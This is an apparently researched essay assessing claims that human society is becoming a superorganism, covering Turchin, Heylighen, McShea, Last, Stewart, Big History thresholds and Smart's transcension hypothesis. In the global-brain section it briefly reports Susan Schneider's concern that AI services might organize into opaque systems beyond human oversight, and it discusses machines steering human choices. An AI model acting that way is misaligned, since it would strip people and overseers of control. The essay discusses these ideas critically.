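Carmel proposes that human society is undergoing a transition in individuality, driven by culture and technology. The largest polity has grown about ten-million-fold, from hundreds of people to more than a billion. He judges that inseparability became nearly complete with the first city-states, because their inhabitants were too specialised to start again alone.

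The growth in size is far too large to be an error, but the other two measures are weaker. The Egyptian count of occupations comes from surviving texts and the American one from a government statistics office, so some of the increase may reflect better records. Carmel has no direct data on early inseparability and infers it mainly from specialisation, so it is not an independent third result. He records only new highs in size and ignores collapses, so that series can only go up.

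His date for inseparability is also questionable. He assumes that most members of a hunter-gatherer band had most of the skills needed to found a new one. But *The origins of human cumulative culture* suggests that specialists came to depend on one another once no single person could master much of their group's knowledge. Even among today's hunter-gatherers, no single person can. Dependence on others may therefore be much older than cities.

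Human societies differ most clearly from the biological cases in reproduction. In bodies and insect colonies, the first specialisation is between members that reproduce and members that don't, and it appears in groups of only hundreds. Human societies of more than a few thousand people all have specialised occupations, but even a society of a billion has no sterile caste. Carmel replies that a society can become more complex through changes in behaviour alone, without changing who has children.

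Carmel acknowledges that any of his three trends could have other causes, and he offers four further predictions. As societies become more complex, they should regulate their members more, meet more of their members' basic needs and win a larger share of legal disputes against them. Population should also depend less on climate. Nejad Kourki challenges the first prediction by citing the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, who point to early cities in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine that managed with less top-down control. Even if regulation did rise, that would be weak evidence that society is becoming an organism, because a complicated economy needs more rules either way.

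### Cooperators who still compete

Heylighen and Campbell (1995) explain why large societies might remain loosely integrated. They classify interactions by how one party's gain in fitness (its prospects of surviving and reproducing) affects the other party's fitness. The table below uses their five types of interaction with invented numbers, and the first party always gains 10 units of fitness.

| Type of interaction | Change for the other party | Total change | First party's relative gain | Example |
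|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-competitive | −15 | −5 | 25 | Trees that grow taller to shade one another |
| Competitive | −10 | 0 | 20 | Foxes and rabbits, with rabbit meat as the prize |
| Partially competitive | −4 | 6 | 14 | Neighbours that share some of their resources |
| Independent | 0 | 10 | 10 | Species that share no resources |
| Synergetic | +3 | 13 | 7 | The alga and fungus in a lichen |

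The synergetic change is best for the pair, but it gives the first party the smallest lead. Natural selection among rivals favours whoever gets ahead, so it can favour a competitive change that adds nothing to the pair's total. Heylighen and Campbell consider the partially competitive case, in which one party loses but the pair gains overall, perhaps the most common.

Ants largely escape this problem because most workers are sterile and can spread their genes only by helping the colony. Human cooperators still have their own children, so they remain genetic competitors. Heylighen and Campbell argue that this has made people "profoundly ambivalent" social animals, inclined to serve both the group and themselves. They suggest that circumstances determine which tendency prevails, and that a threat from outsiders strongly encourages loyalty to the group.

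Others think people have gone much further. *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 17: The Crude Human Superorganism*, an essay from Prosocial World, calls human evolution a "full-fledged major transition" because human groups suppressed differences in fitness among their members, which made competition between groups the main evolutionary force. *Ultrasociality without group selection* (Krasnow, 2016) argues instead that much of human social psychology is older than farming and evolved because it helped individuals gain from cooperation. If Krasnow is right, people can be extremely cooperative without having become parts of a larger individual.

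### Four kinds of social control

According to Heylighen and Campbell, complex societies restrain this competition through at least four mechanisms. One is mutual monitoring, in which people who know one another notice and punish cheating. This works well in small groups but fails when members don't all meet one another anymore. It can also work against a larger organization, as when factory workers cover up for a careless colleague.

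Internalised restraint works even when nobody is watching. Heylighen and Campbell suggest that ancient states spent so much on temples and royal tombs partly because these made an afterlife of rewards and punishments more credible. Such restraint weakens when a large population comes to hold many different beliefs.

Law relies on written rules and on specialists who enforce them. It is the closest of the four to a thermostat, and Heylighen and Campbell suggest that Powers may have seen no control in society because the other three fit that model poorly. No state could afford to rely on law alone, because it would need a police officer next to every citizen. Law also gives officials power, which they may use for themselves.

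Markets restrain greed without a central authority, because a seller who asks too much loses customers to others. But markets have no fixed goal. When a shortage pushes up a price, supply usually increases, but often not enough to bring the price all the way back. Sometimes feedback even pushes the price higher, as when speculators buy because it is rising. Markets also depend on the other mechanisms, since either side in a sale can gain by cheating.

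The four mechanisms can conflict, as when a person's religion, employer, friends and government each require something different, and no higher mechanism reconciles them. Heylighen and Campbell therefore find it hard to see any integrated metasystem in modern society, although they count all four mechanisms as social control. Their conclusion matters because they were developing Turchin's theory and defined control broadly enough to favour it.

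### McShea's four reasons for doubt

McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, compares human societies with the cells, bodies and animal colonies that formed in earlier transitions. He asks whether human societies became individuals by the same process, and concludes that people do not look as if "they are even on the same road". He does not claim to have shown that no human transition occurred.

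One reason is that human groups have poor boundaries. For natural selection to turn a group into an individual, the group must first be distinct, with more or stronger connections inside than outside. Cells sit inside organs, and organs inside bodies, but a person can belong at once to a family, a tennis club, a profession and a religion, none of which fits inside another. McShea compares these overlapping groups to a box of chocolates that melt and run together. An army's chain of command isn't this kind of nesting either, because sergeants obey captains without being parts of them.

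Carmel treats the rise of the telephone and the internet as a possible sign of integration, but on McShea's account such connections may undo it. The effect depends largely on whether the new connections are within a group or between groups. Suppose that each member of a village has 20 contacts inside it and 5 outside, and that better communications raise these figures to 25 and 40. The villagers are now more connected to one another, but the share of their contacts inside the village has fallen from 80 to 38 per cent, so the village is less distinct, even if the world as a whole is more integrated.

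McShea's next reason is that most societies probably leave no daughter societies, though some split or found colonies. Selection builds complex adaptations mainly through reproduction, because many offspring can try out many variations at the same time. It can also favor growth or persistence. A whale that puts more energy into growth can outdo its rivals without having more young, and a single-celled organism that survives a drought as a cyst can outlast its rivals. Societies tend to spread or persist, and McShea thinks this kind of selection is too slow and weak to produce a highly integrated individual.

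Nejad Kourki considers this the most important of the four objections. The main reply is cultural group selection, the theory that groups with more cooperative customs displace others. Conformity helps by keeping members of a group alike and different groups distinct. But the philosopher Kim Sterelny, whose argument Nejad Kourki reports, doubts that early human groups were suitable units for such selection. Bands exchanged members too freely to differ much, while the larger groups that shared a language did not act together. Sterelny adds that a group's growth is not the same as its reproduction, just as a large tree is not fitter merely because it has more cells.

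The same problem is worse for a single global society, which Carmel mentions as an alternative to the largest polity. It would have clear boundaries, since nobody would be outside it, but no rivals. Heylighen and Campbell similarly doubted Turchin's prediction of a world government because they saw no obvious way for selection to act at that level. Business firms look more promising because they start up and go bankrupt at a high rate. But executives move between them, and a new firm need not inherit its organisation from any parent.

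McShea also finds the human division of labour unimpressive beside that of cells or insects. He cites a model by Carl Simpson that explains why specialised reproduction tends to evolve before other kinds of specialisation. If 5 per cent of a colony's members are defective, a new colony founded by 50 members chosen at random has only about an 8 per cent chance of starting without a defective member. With a single founder, the chance is 95 per cent. A colony that reproduces through a few specialists can therefore start afresh with few defects, and its other members can then specialise in other work. Simpson found the predicted pattern across thousands of social and colonial species. Human societies have no such reproductive specialists, and almost any small group that includes both sexes could found a new population.

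People also change jobs, while a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell. Carmel's list of 5,412 occupations shows how many kinds of work people do, but not how committed each person is to one kind. McShea allows that this flexibility may work better than permanent specialisation, and argues only that it differs from what happened in other transitions.

His last reason is that people have not clearly lost any parts. The ancestors of mitochondria lost many of their genes, and workers in some insect species have no ovaries. Human brains may have shrunk over the past few thousand years, but this does not show that social life has removed any structures. McShea adds that people can still physically survive alone in the wild, which none of their cells can do. This last reason is the weakest of the four when applied to Carmel's hypothesis, because 12,000 years is only about 500 human generations,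 and a cultural transition might change behaviour long before it changed anatomy.

McShea calls much of his own evidence impressionistic and says that researchers would need to measure connections, rates of social reproduction, job changes and anatomical parts. He leaves open whether human societies have made little progress towards becoming individuals or have progressed by such a different route that the same name may be misleading.

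### Which kind of transition does the evidence support?

There is a strong case that human society has a new inheritance system. Language and culture pass on vast amounts of information that genes do not contain, and people depend on that information to survive. None of McShea's four reasons counts against this, because he deliberately sets aside the method of inheritance.

Customs, laws and markets all restrict what people do. If such loose control is enough for a metasystem transition, society has gone through many, including the formation of every state. A single controller that coordinates a whole society is much harder to find.

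There is little evidence that human society has completed a transition in individuality. Bourke defines an individual as a physically discrete whole whose interdependent parts work towards common reproductive goals, with little conflict among them. Human societies clearly have interdependent parts, but they are not physically discrete, and their members do not share reproductive goals. Nejad Kourki points out that parts can depend on one another without the whole becoming able to reproduce.

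People's dependence on society also differs from a cell's dependence on its body or an ant's on its colony. Heylighen and Campbell note that each ant nest has its own smell, which prevents workers from moving to another nest and ties their fate to the colony's. Most people need some society, but many can emigrate from one to another. Carmel writes that in a fully inseparable society a person's fate depends completely on the society's, yet people often outlive the states they were born in.

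A partial transition is still possible, but its supporters disagree about what is becoming an individual and when the process began. In the 2023 issue, one proposal is tribes with distinct cultures at least half a million years ago, another is the first farming villages, and Carmel's is the states of the past few thousand years. *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution*, by an economist, proposes the economic system that grew out of grain farming. By contrast, biologists who study the origin of animals disagree about many details but agree that the new individual was a body made of cells.

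Anyone who claims that AI will complete humanity's integration into a superorganism therefore needs to argue that the earlier stages of that integration have already happened. The claim that AI will change how people store and pass on information rests on a better-established premise, which is that people already pass on through culture much of what other species pass on through genes.

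## What did Turchin and his successors expect to come next?

Turchin expected some people to join together far more closely than the members of any existing society. He and Joslyn made this forecast in October 1989 in Principia Cybernetica's *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, a list of 21 short statements about knowledge, evolution and human values. They regarded the formation of human society as an ongoing metasystem transition and predicted that it would continue in two dimensions, width and depth.

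In width, existing cultures would grow into a world society with a world government, and the biosphere would come under human control. In depth, people would connect their nervous systems directly and become "human super-beings". Turchin and Joslyn don't explain how this would work, and they admit their ideas about it are "very abstract and vague".

### Super-beings and human plankton

One attraction of merging was immortality. Turchin and Joslyn thought of a person as a way of organizing matter, with consciousness at the highest level of control. They argued that this organization could survive a partial change of material, and perhaps a complete one, so members of a super-being might outlive their original bodies. They thought members would also keep changing, as genes have, and that the people of the far future might differ from us as much as we differ from viruses.

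Turchin had earlier imagined a super-being that included all of humanity, but by 1989 he and Joslyn thought this unlikely. They reasoned that new levels of life have not replaced the old ones, since human bodies are only a small part of all living matter and simple organisms such as plankton are still abundant. They also held that joining had to be voluntary, and they expected that few people would want to join and the rest would live on as "human plankton".

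Turchin and Joslyn predict that this majority will be unable to compete with the integrated minority, which will eventually control the universe. Plankton are a poor analogy for that, since they have done very well alongside larger organisms. The main argument is about space travel, where a voyage of fifty generations would take about 1,250 years and the people who set out would never arrive. Turchin and Joslyn think that nobody would set out without being there for the reward, so only integrated, immortal beings will go. But this is an argument for long life, not for merging, because an unmerged person who lived for 2,000 years would have the same incentive. The choice to join is also less free than it sounds if those who decline end up in a universe that the others control.

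It is unclear what would control a super-being. Connecting people directly might only make their mental states depend on one another. In the Manifesto, control requires a will, which Turchin and Joslyn define as an agency that chooses among possible actions and so restricts what a system does. So either the super-being would have to make its own choices, or some members would control the others. Turchin and Joslyn seem to mean the first, but their only evidence is the analogy with cells that became bodies.

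### Who is at the top of the hierarchy?

The Manifesto forecasts merged humans rather than autonomous machines. It mentions computers only as an example of how much information people can now store and retrieve. A super-being might have artificial parts, or even consist entirely of them, but its members would still be continuations of human persons.

Turchin and Joslyn make a similar assumption about computing. In their account for Principia Cybernetica, the human user is always at the top of an instrument's control hierarchy. If an AI system writes a program that the user would once have written, it adds a level to the hierarchy, but the user still decides what to request. The claim is almost true by definition, because an instrument is something that somebody uses, but it doesn't show that every machine will remain an instrument.

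The definition of a metasystem transition does not require a human at the top. In the formula control of A = A′, A could be a person's choice of goals and A′ a machine's control of those choices. This would count as a metasystem transition even with one person and one machine, since the minimum scale is one. Under the definition in terms of copies, the machine must also control how new copies, in this case people, come into being.

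A machine can also take the top place without controlling anyone. If a program takes over from a caretaker who opens and closes a building's heating valves, the hierarchy has a new top but the same number of levels, so no transition has occurred. An AI system that worked entirely by itself might therefore produce no metasystem transition, while a much simpler program that steered people's choices might produce one.

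It can be hard to tell which has happened. To find the highest controller, one has to ask who or what sets the machine's goals. When a driver picks a destination and an app picks the route, the driver is at the top. If the app starts to suggest destinations and the driver usually accepts, the app controls the driver's choice in the loose sense. On Powers's stricter view, drivers keep control as long as they can refuse. If a restaurant pays the app's owner to send drivers there, the owner and the restaurateur are at the top, using the app to influence the driver.

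### The global brain

Heylighen calls the Principia Cybernetica Project "essentially dormant" now, but he has continued to work on what comes next. His forecast gives machines a larger part than Turchin's did. He defines the global brain as the "distributed intelligence" of all people and machines that interact through the Internet, and describes it as the nervous system of a social superorganism. People don't need to connect their nervous systems to take part, and nobody is left out, but they also don't get the explicit choice that Turchin and Joslyn promised.

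Heylighen, Beigi and Vidal (2024), in *The Third Story of the Universe*, describe humanity, its technology and the ecosystems it controls as one planetary superorganism. They call it the noosphere, or sphere of thought, a term from the palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky. It has no central controller; demand in one place draws in supply from another. Shipping routes and pipelines carry these supplies as blood vessels would, and the Internet carries information as nerves do. Members of the superorganism can be aware of more than they perceive themselves. An ant can respond to food that another ant has found because chemical signals pass through the colony, and people can similarly act on what someone on another continent has noticed.

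Heylighen and colleagues' main evidence that this system is intelligent and resilient is the response to the Covid pandemic. Scientists around the world isolated an unknown virus within months, sequenced its genome and developed vaccines in record time. Millions of people died, but Heylighen and colleagues point out that there was no famine or economic collapse. The response shows how quickly people in different countries can work together, but it doesn't establish that humanity is a single organism, because separate societies that trade and share research could have done the same. Heylighen and colleagues themselves say that humanity is less integrated than an ant colony and still has a lot of internal conflict.

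In 1995 Heylighen and Campbell could hardly see an integrated metasystem in modern society, and they raised the difficulty of reconciling the demands of employers, religions and governments. In a later definition, Heylighen treats people as so interdependent that they already form a superorganism. The Internet had spread in the meantime, but faster communication does not reconcile those demands.

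In *What is the noosphere?*, Vidal (2024) distinguishes the noosphere as a planetary superorganism from the noosphere as a sphere of mind that stores, processes and spreads information. Vidal calls the noosphere a major evolutionary transition. The sphere of mind fits the biologists' idea of a new inheritance system quite well, but the superorganism does not fit their idea of a new individual, because people still have children of their own and the planet has no offspring. Vidal expects the Earth to become more like a living system once it runs on sunlight and expels its waste into space, but that would give it something like a metabolism, not a way to reproduce. Ronfeldt argues more generally, in *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, that Heylighen and Stewart spend too much effort looking for the organs of society and would do better to study its forms of organization.

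In Hunger for Wholeness' interview *Why AI Optimism and Our Values can Synergize with Francis Heylighen*, Heylighen says he is optimistic about AI systems such as ChatGPT, though he has long criticized social media. He considers "artificial intelligence" a misnomer, because these systems learned from texts by millions of people and so contain collective human intelligence. He calls AI a "spokesperson for the noosphere". He isn't afraid that it will become independent because, he says, it can only repeat what people have put in. He hopes for a symbiosis in which machines do the repetitive work and people add new ideas.

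AI systems have found mathematical proofs that were in no human text, so the premise that AI can only repeat is out of date. Even if the premise were true, an AI system could depend on people for information and still direct much of what they do, just as a shepherd depends on the flock for a living and still decides where it grazes.

Others who use the same metaphor expect machines to do more of the thinking. The journalist Robert Wright, quoted in Undark's (2026) review of his book *The God Test*, describes a future global brain whose neurons "increasingly consist not just of human brains but of AIs". The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) worries about who would control such a network. She argues that many people are already becoming nodes in one, and that AI services from different companies might organize themselves into larger, opaque systems that the usual methods for keeping AI in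 line with human intentions don't work on. Neither the user nor any single machine would then be in control. Heylighen finds the lack of a central controller reassuring, but in this scenario it is a risk.

### Information, energy and control

In *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory* (2015), Cadell Last, a researcher at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, argues from human history that humans have already gone through three metasystem transitions and may be at the beginning of a fourth. In each transition, a new medium of information let people organize the use of a new energy source. The extra energy supported more people and freed some of them to work with the new information. New controls then stabilized the larger society.

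| Transition | Information medium | Energy source | Level of control | People in each unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | Language | Hunted and cooked meat | Bands and tribes | Typically 100–250 |
| Agricultural | Writing | Crops and livestock | Chiefdoms and kingdoms | 1,000 to 100 million |
| Industrial | Printing press | Fossil fuels | Nation-states | Up to 1–1.5 billion |
| Forecast | Internet | Mainly solar power, or nuclear fusion | Left open | 8–12 billion |

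In *Information-Energy Metasystem Model*, Last shortens this to A + B = C, where A is the selection of better information processing, B is control of a richer energy source, and C is the new control system. The letters don't stand for quantities, so the formula can't predict how much information or energy a transition needs. Last also finds that each level of control covers more territory and forms in less time. The hunting transition took hundreds of thousands of years or more, the agricultural one took thousands, and the industrial one has taken centuries.

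The historical match is looser than the table suggests. People farmed for thousands of years before anyone wrote, and Çatalhöyük grew to thousands of inhabitants without writing. Last says that large agricultural societies needed writing to stabilize them, but the Inca Empire, one of Last's own examples, kept its records on knotted cords. Printers in East Asia had movable type by 1041, about seven centuries before Britain industrialized. Last notes that printing had a much greater effect in Europe, which suggests that other conditions mattered at least as much. There are also only three past cases, and that number depends on what one includes, since giving the telegraph and electricity their own row would make it four.

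The forecast is weakest on the controller, even though Last says that new control systems define a metasystem transition. Last mentions a world political body, closer cooperation between states as in the European Union, stronger local government, and a new kind of control that uses AI and collective intelligence. Stronger local government would not be a higher level of control. Last (2015), a journal article with the same title as the short statement, favours controls that are distributed, digital and democratic. *Global Commons in the Global Brain* (Last, 2016) responds to disruption by AI and robotics by proposing networks that combine automation with human collaboration and replace both the state and the market. These proposals, made years before ChatGPT, use machines to help people govern themselves, and none of them puts a machine in charge.

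### A global organization built on purpose

Stewart thinks people will have to create the next level deliberately. *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity* (Stewart, 2019) applies his theory of managers, who suppress free riders, to the whole planet. A global government would reward countries that cooperate and restrain those that don't. It would manage an organization that includes nations, ecosystems and technologies such as AI. In time this organization would learn to set its own goals, make plans and act as a whole, a process Stewart calls "entification". In an essay on Integral World, he describes the result as a global society in symbiosis with its technologies.

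Stewart assumes that humans will do the managing, at least initially, but his theory doesn't require it. He counts RNA molecules in early protocells as managers, because they supported useful reactions and suppressed wasteful ones. By that standard, a machine that could reward and punish countries would also qualify as a manager.

Stewart argues for deliberate action because a single global organization has no rivals, so natural selection cannot improve it. The same problem made Heylighen and Campbell doubt a world government. It is a good point, but it also weakens his forecast. Stewart accepts the philosopher Karl Popper's objection that nobody should extend a past trend into the future without showing that its causes will continue, and by his own account one of the main causes stops at the global level. He replies that people can foresee what selection would eliminate and avoid it, and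 that planetary organizations may eventually face competition from other planets. Even with these replies, his forecast is mostly a recommendation to act deliberately.

Stewart argues that anyone who wants humanity to survive indefinitely must logically want it to follow the trajectory towards integration. This follows only if integration is the safest course. Suppose ten separate societies each have a one in ten chance of collapsing in a given century. If the collapses are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, far lower than for one global society with a one in a hundred chance of collapse. Stewart is mainly worried about nuclear war and climate change, which could strike all ten at once, so his case is stronger than this calculation implies. His case depends on how many of the serious dangers are shared, and on whether a global government would create new ones.

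In *Human Superintelligence*, Stewart (2024) applies the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to human minds, though it usually refers to AI systems building better AI systems. He means that people can observe how they think, correct the strategies that fail, and then improve how they make those corrections. In the opening chapter, which doesn't discuss AI, he says that humanity needs these abilities to build a global society. He says that this step will probably never happen on Earth if it doesn't happen this century.

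### Could the forecasts be shown wrong?

The forecasts differ a good deal in how much they risk.

| Forecast | New controller | What it would control | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-beings | Not specified | People with connected nervous systems | Nothing by any particular date |
| Global brain | The network as a whole | Flows of goods, information and work | A lasting decline in global cooperation |
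| Last's fourth transition | Left open | Nation-states | Nation-states still dominant after 2050 |
| Stewart's global organization | A global government | Nations, ecosystems and technology | A secure world in 2100 without one |

If no super-beings appeared, Turchin and Joslyn could always say that the super-beings were still to come. Heylighen admits that he can predict little. He compares evolution to a ball dropped on a mountain, which will certainly end up lower, though nobody can know where. He and his colleagues expect the noosphere to solve its problems faster and faster, but they treat slow progress on climate change as a sign that the problem is hard, not as evidence against the noosphere's intelligence.

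Stewart offers several tests of his theory. One is that cooperative organizations on other planets should also form nested levels, which nobody can check yet. He even suggests that older planetary civilizations are keeping quiet to avoid interfering, and can be expected to appear once humanity has formed a global organization. A more useful test is his prediction that competition between nations is highly likely to destroy civilization this century unless people make major changes. Either a collapse or a successful global government would fit his theory, but lasting security among independent nations would not.

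Last suggests that the nation-state could be fundamentally disrupted in the first half of this century. The proposed link between information, energy and control would look doubtful if the Internet reached nearly everyone and solar power became the main source of energy, but nation-states remained the highest effective level of control. Last could still answer that the new controls were late, since the theory doesn't say how long they should take to form.

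## Do Big History and evolutionary development make AI the next step?

Turchin and the biologists mostly write about living things. The historian David Christian starts with the Big Bang, in an approach he named Big History, and divides the whole story at eight "thresholds of increasing complexity". OER Project's *An Introduction to Big History*, part of an online school course, defines a threshold as a moment when specific ingredients come together under the right conditions and form something new and more complex. Spier (2022), in *Thresholds of Increasing Complexity in Big History*, takes this list from a talk Christian gave in 2011:

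1. The Big Bang
2. The first stars
3. New chemical elements
4. The Earth and the solar system
5. Life on Earth
6. The human species
7. Agriculture
8. The modern revolution

New elements are the easiest case. The ingredients are hydrogen and helium, the condition is the great heat and pressure inside stars, and the results include carbon and iron, which can form rocky planets and complicated molecules. Spier, who helped Christian develop the field, accepts this case because physicists can state the temperatures and pressures it requires. He says nobody can specify the conditions for life, humans or agriculture in the same way, and that chance also played a considerable part in them.

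Spier wants big historians to drop the threshold scheme, mainly because Christian has never said which increases in complexity count as thresholds. The list leaves out photosynthesis, the use of fire, the first states and computer networks. When Spier raised this in private, defenders replied that the choice was arbitrary but useful for teaching. The last three thresholds all fall within human history, which, even counting from seven million years ago, takes up only about 0.05 per cent of the time since the Big Bang.

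### Candidates for the ninth threshold

In *The Ninth Threshold*, Christian proposes that the next step is a "conscious planet" rather than AI. On such a planet, people's deliberate decisions, for example about greenhouse gases, shape the future of the whole Earth. This requires, among other things, a species that is powerful enough to change its planet on purpose and whose members can work together on a planetary scale. He compares people to the cells of a super-organism, much as Heylighen does. But billions of people can each make decisions that affect the climate without the planet making any decision.

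Others connect the ninth threshold with AI, though often indirectly. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reports that the big historian Akop Nazaretyan dated the threshold by the "singularity", a point around the middle of this century at which extrapolated curves of change become vertical. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the idea in 2005, expected the singularity in about 2045 and gave AI the main role in it. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as the latest of 14 milestones since people first controlled fire, and as about as important as the Internet, though without using Christian's numbering.

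Tvede (2025) argues in a *China Daily* article that, just as stars made heavier elements by putting simple ones under immense pressure, data centres are concentrating information and so producing intelligence that can work without people. The analogy is weak. Physicists know why compressed hydrogen fuses, but concentrating information isn't enough to produce intelligence, as a disk full of random numbers shows.

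There may also be no further increase in complexity. *Profiling 'Threshold 9'*, an essay on the global future, argues that the most likely outcome, barring a catastrophe or a breakthrough in energy, is a slow decline over decades or centuries as fossil fuels become scarcer. Such a decline could transform human life, but it would not be a threshold, because the definition covers only increases in complexity. Spier also objects to this restriction.

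AI easily meets the course's definition of a threshold. The ingredients are computer chips, human writings and training methods, the conditions include plentiful electricity and investment, and the new property is the ability to do intellectual work without a person. But a threshold doesn't require control or reproduction, since the first stars are on the list and had no controller or heredity. AI could therefore be the ninth threshold and still be a tool that doesn't control people or reproduce. Calling AI a threshold also doesn't settle what people would lose. In Christian's version people are the parts of the new system, while in Tvede's they are only its builders.

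### Energy flow per gram

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson offers a measurement instead of a list like Christian's. In Spier's summary of his account, complex things can form only where energy flows through matter, and the disorder they produce has to go somewhere. It leaves as low-energy radiation into space, which the expansion of the universe keeps large, cold and mostly empty.

Chaisson compares systems by how much energy flows through each gram of them per second. A chart accompanying *The ascent of life* (Chorost, 2012) shows his values rising from galaxies and stars through planets, plants, animals and brains to society, on a scale from 1 to 1 million ergs per gram per second. An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule, so one watt per kilogram equals 10,000 ergs per gram per second. The table below lists some values calculated from round figures for power and mass, including one for a toaster.

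| System | Power | Mass | Ergs per gram per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts | 2 × 10³⁰ kg | 2 |
| Human body at rest | 100 watts | 70 kg | 14,000 |
| Human brain | 20 watts | 1.4 kg | 140,000 |
| World society, per person | 2,500 watts | 50 kg | 500,000 |
| Toaster | 900 watts | 1.5 kg | 6 million |

A toaster has a higher value than a brain, so a high value can't be enough to make something complex. The value for society also depends on which mass is counted. The table counts only people's bodies. If it also included buildings, roads and machines, and these came to 100 tonnes per person, society's value would be about 250, far below that of a resting human body.

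A data-centre processor that weighs 2 kilograms and draws 1,000 watts would score 5 million. On this measure AI hardware ranks above brains and societies but slightly below the toaster. Halving the processor's power without changing what it computes would halve its score. The size of the energy flow is therefore a poor reason to call AI a new stage, though Chaisson may well be right that complex things need a flow of energy.

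### Evolution and development

The futurist John Smart argues that some steps in the history of the universe were bound to happen. He starts from biology, where identical twins grow the same organs in the same order but have different fingerprints. Smart calls predictable processes, like the growth of the organs, "development" and unpredictable ones "evolution", and he applies both words to the whole universe. Two stars of the same type, for example, go through the same stages, which makes this development.

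Smart includes the rise of technological intelligence among the apparently predictable trends. On this view, which company builds a particular AI system may be an accident, but the arrival of machine intelligence is more like a predictable stage of development, such as the growth of an embryo's heart. Smart calls this a "speculative philosophy" and writes "evo devo" without a hyphen to distinguish it from evo-devo, the established branch of biology that studies how development evolves.

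The idea has a long history. *Development of the universe*, a 2008 blog post, compares it with Auguste Comte's fixed stages of society, Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's belief that species have a youth and an old age, and Teilhard's view that evolution was heading towards a single goal. The post adds that stars do change in a regular way, so the question is which other processes do.

Biologists can call an embryo's growth predictable because they have watched many embryos, but they know of only one planet with life. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, he argued, people should expect to find themselves on a younger Earth. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that human evolution included one or two extremely improbable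 steps.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that the environment caused the delay. If complex cells and animals could not evolve until the Earth's surface had become suitable for them, intelligence could have arrived late without being improbable. This would help Smart's case. But Mills and colleagues offer this explanation as a testable alternative. They do not claim to have refuted Carter or think that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable.

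### The transcension hypothesis

Smart's most ambitious prediction is that advanced civilisations leave the visible universe. He presented it at a Royal Society conference in 2010 and published it two years later as *The transcension hypothesis*. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence does best in forms that are smaller, denser, faster and more efficient. Smart calls these "inner space".
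2. This trend leads eventually to something like a black hole, which may be an ideal place to compute, collect energy and merge with other civilisations.
3. A civilisation that gets there disappears from outside view.
4. Because the process is developmental, almost every advanced civilisation goes through it. The few that stay in ordinary space are developmental failures.
5. People therefore see no other civilisations, even if many have existed.

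The conclusion is an answer to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where all the aliens were. Mills and colleagues explain that the question seems hard because even slow ships could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, far less than its age of about 10 billion years. Smart also suggests that we receive no messages because distances rule out most two-way conversation, and a one-way message would make its receivers more like its senders. He thinks advanced civilisations would avoid this because they would want to preserve their differences.

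Last uses a similar idea, which he calls STEM compression (for space, time, energy and matter), in his theory of human metasystem transitions. But he means that larger societies can act across more territory in less time. The kingdoms and nation-states he describes grew outwards, so their growth is not evidence for Smart's prediction that civilisations will shrink and intelligence will move into inner space.

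Smart proposes testing two predictions. The first is that as each civilisation develops non-biological intelligence, its radio and television signals should stop, and later its planet should vanish from telescopes too. The second is that planets with signs of life should be scarcer in a ring nearer the centre of the galaxy, where civilisations are older, than in the rest of the habitable zone. The second is the better test because it would fail if astronomers found such planets to be just as common in the ring, whereas radio signals might stop for ordinary reasons, such as a change to cables or a war.

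The prediction that almost nobody stays behind is the weakest part. Ten years before Smart's paper, Leitl (2002) objected to an earlier version of the idea on a mailing list, arguing that a single culture that didn't transcend would multiply until others could detect it from very far away. If 10,000 civilisations had arisen in the galaxy and 99.9 per cent of them had left, ten would remain, and any one of them might have had time to spread. Smart answers that failures are very rare late in biological development, but a failure rate of one in a thousand, which would be very low for embryos, might still be too high for civilisations. Leitl also complained that the idea needed "magic physics", and nobody yet knows how a civilisation could live in or near a black hole.

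The failure to find alien signals may not be a puzzle. According to Mills and colleagues, most scientists who search for them aren't surprised to have found none, because they have searched so little of the sky. *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026) proposes a newer variant of transcension that is harder to test. This "unconstrained transcension" puts advanced civilisations beyond human powers of detection, so no failed search could count against it.

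### Is change accelerating towards a date?

Smart, Kurzweil and Nazaretyan think major changes have been coming faster and faster. Pettersson and Coren tried to quantify this. Heylighen objects that the observer partly chooses the levels, and that nine cases are very few to base a law on. Pettersson's levels range in mass from a particle of 10⁻²⁷ grams to a nation of 10¹² grams, so he plots them on a logarithmic scale, where each unit is a factor of ten. The largest nation weighs about 10,000 times as much as the smallest, but that is only 4 units out of 39. With so much room to choose a "typical" nation, it isn't hard to get the points to lie near a straight line. Coren's figures have much the same problem.

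Longer lists seem to give a more impressive result. In 2002 Theodore Modis compiled a list of 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the Internet, and Kurzweil later used a version of it. Korotayev divided one by the number of years from each milestone to the next, which gives a rate of change, and found that the rate in year t was very close to

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

The formula gives about one major change per thousand years in AD 29 and about one per century in 1829, 200 years before 2029. In 2029 it gives an infinite rate. Kurzweil had called the curve exponential, but an exponential curve never becomes infinite.

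The best argument for the curve is that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov found it independently, using a shorter list of events drawn from entirely different sources. The two lists differ on most of the events between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, but Korotayev found almost the same formula for Panov's list, with the rate becoming infinite in 2027. He writes that he took such lists seriously only after seeing this match.

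However, a list can produce this formula even if history has not accelerated. Suppose someone picks events from 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago, each half as long ago as the one before. The first gap is 800 years, so the rate at the start is 1/800, or 2/1,600. The next rate is 1/400, or 2/800. The rate is always 2 divided by the number of years before the present, which is nearly Korotayev's formula with the present as the singularity. Modis's list has almost this spacing. It goes from 10 billion years ago to 50 years ago in 25 steps, and each date is on average about 2.1 times closer to the present than the one before.

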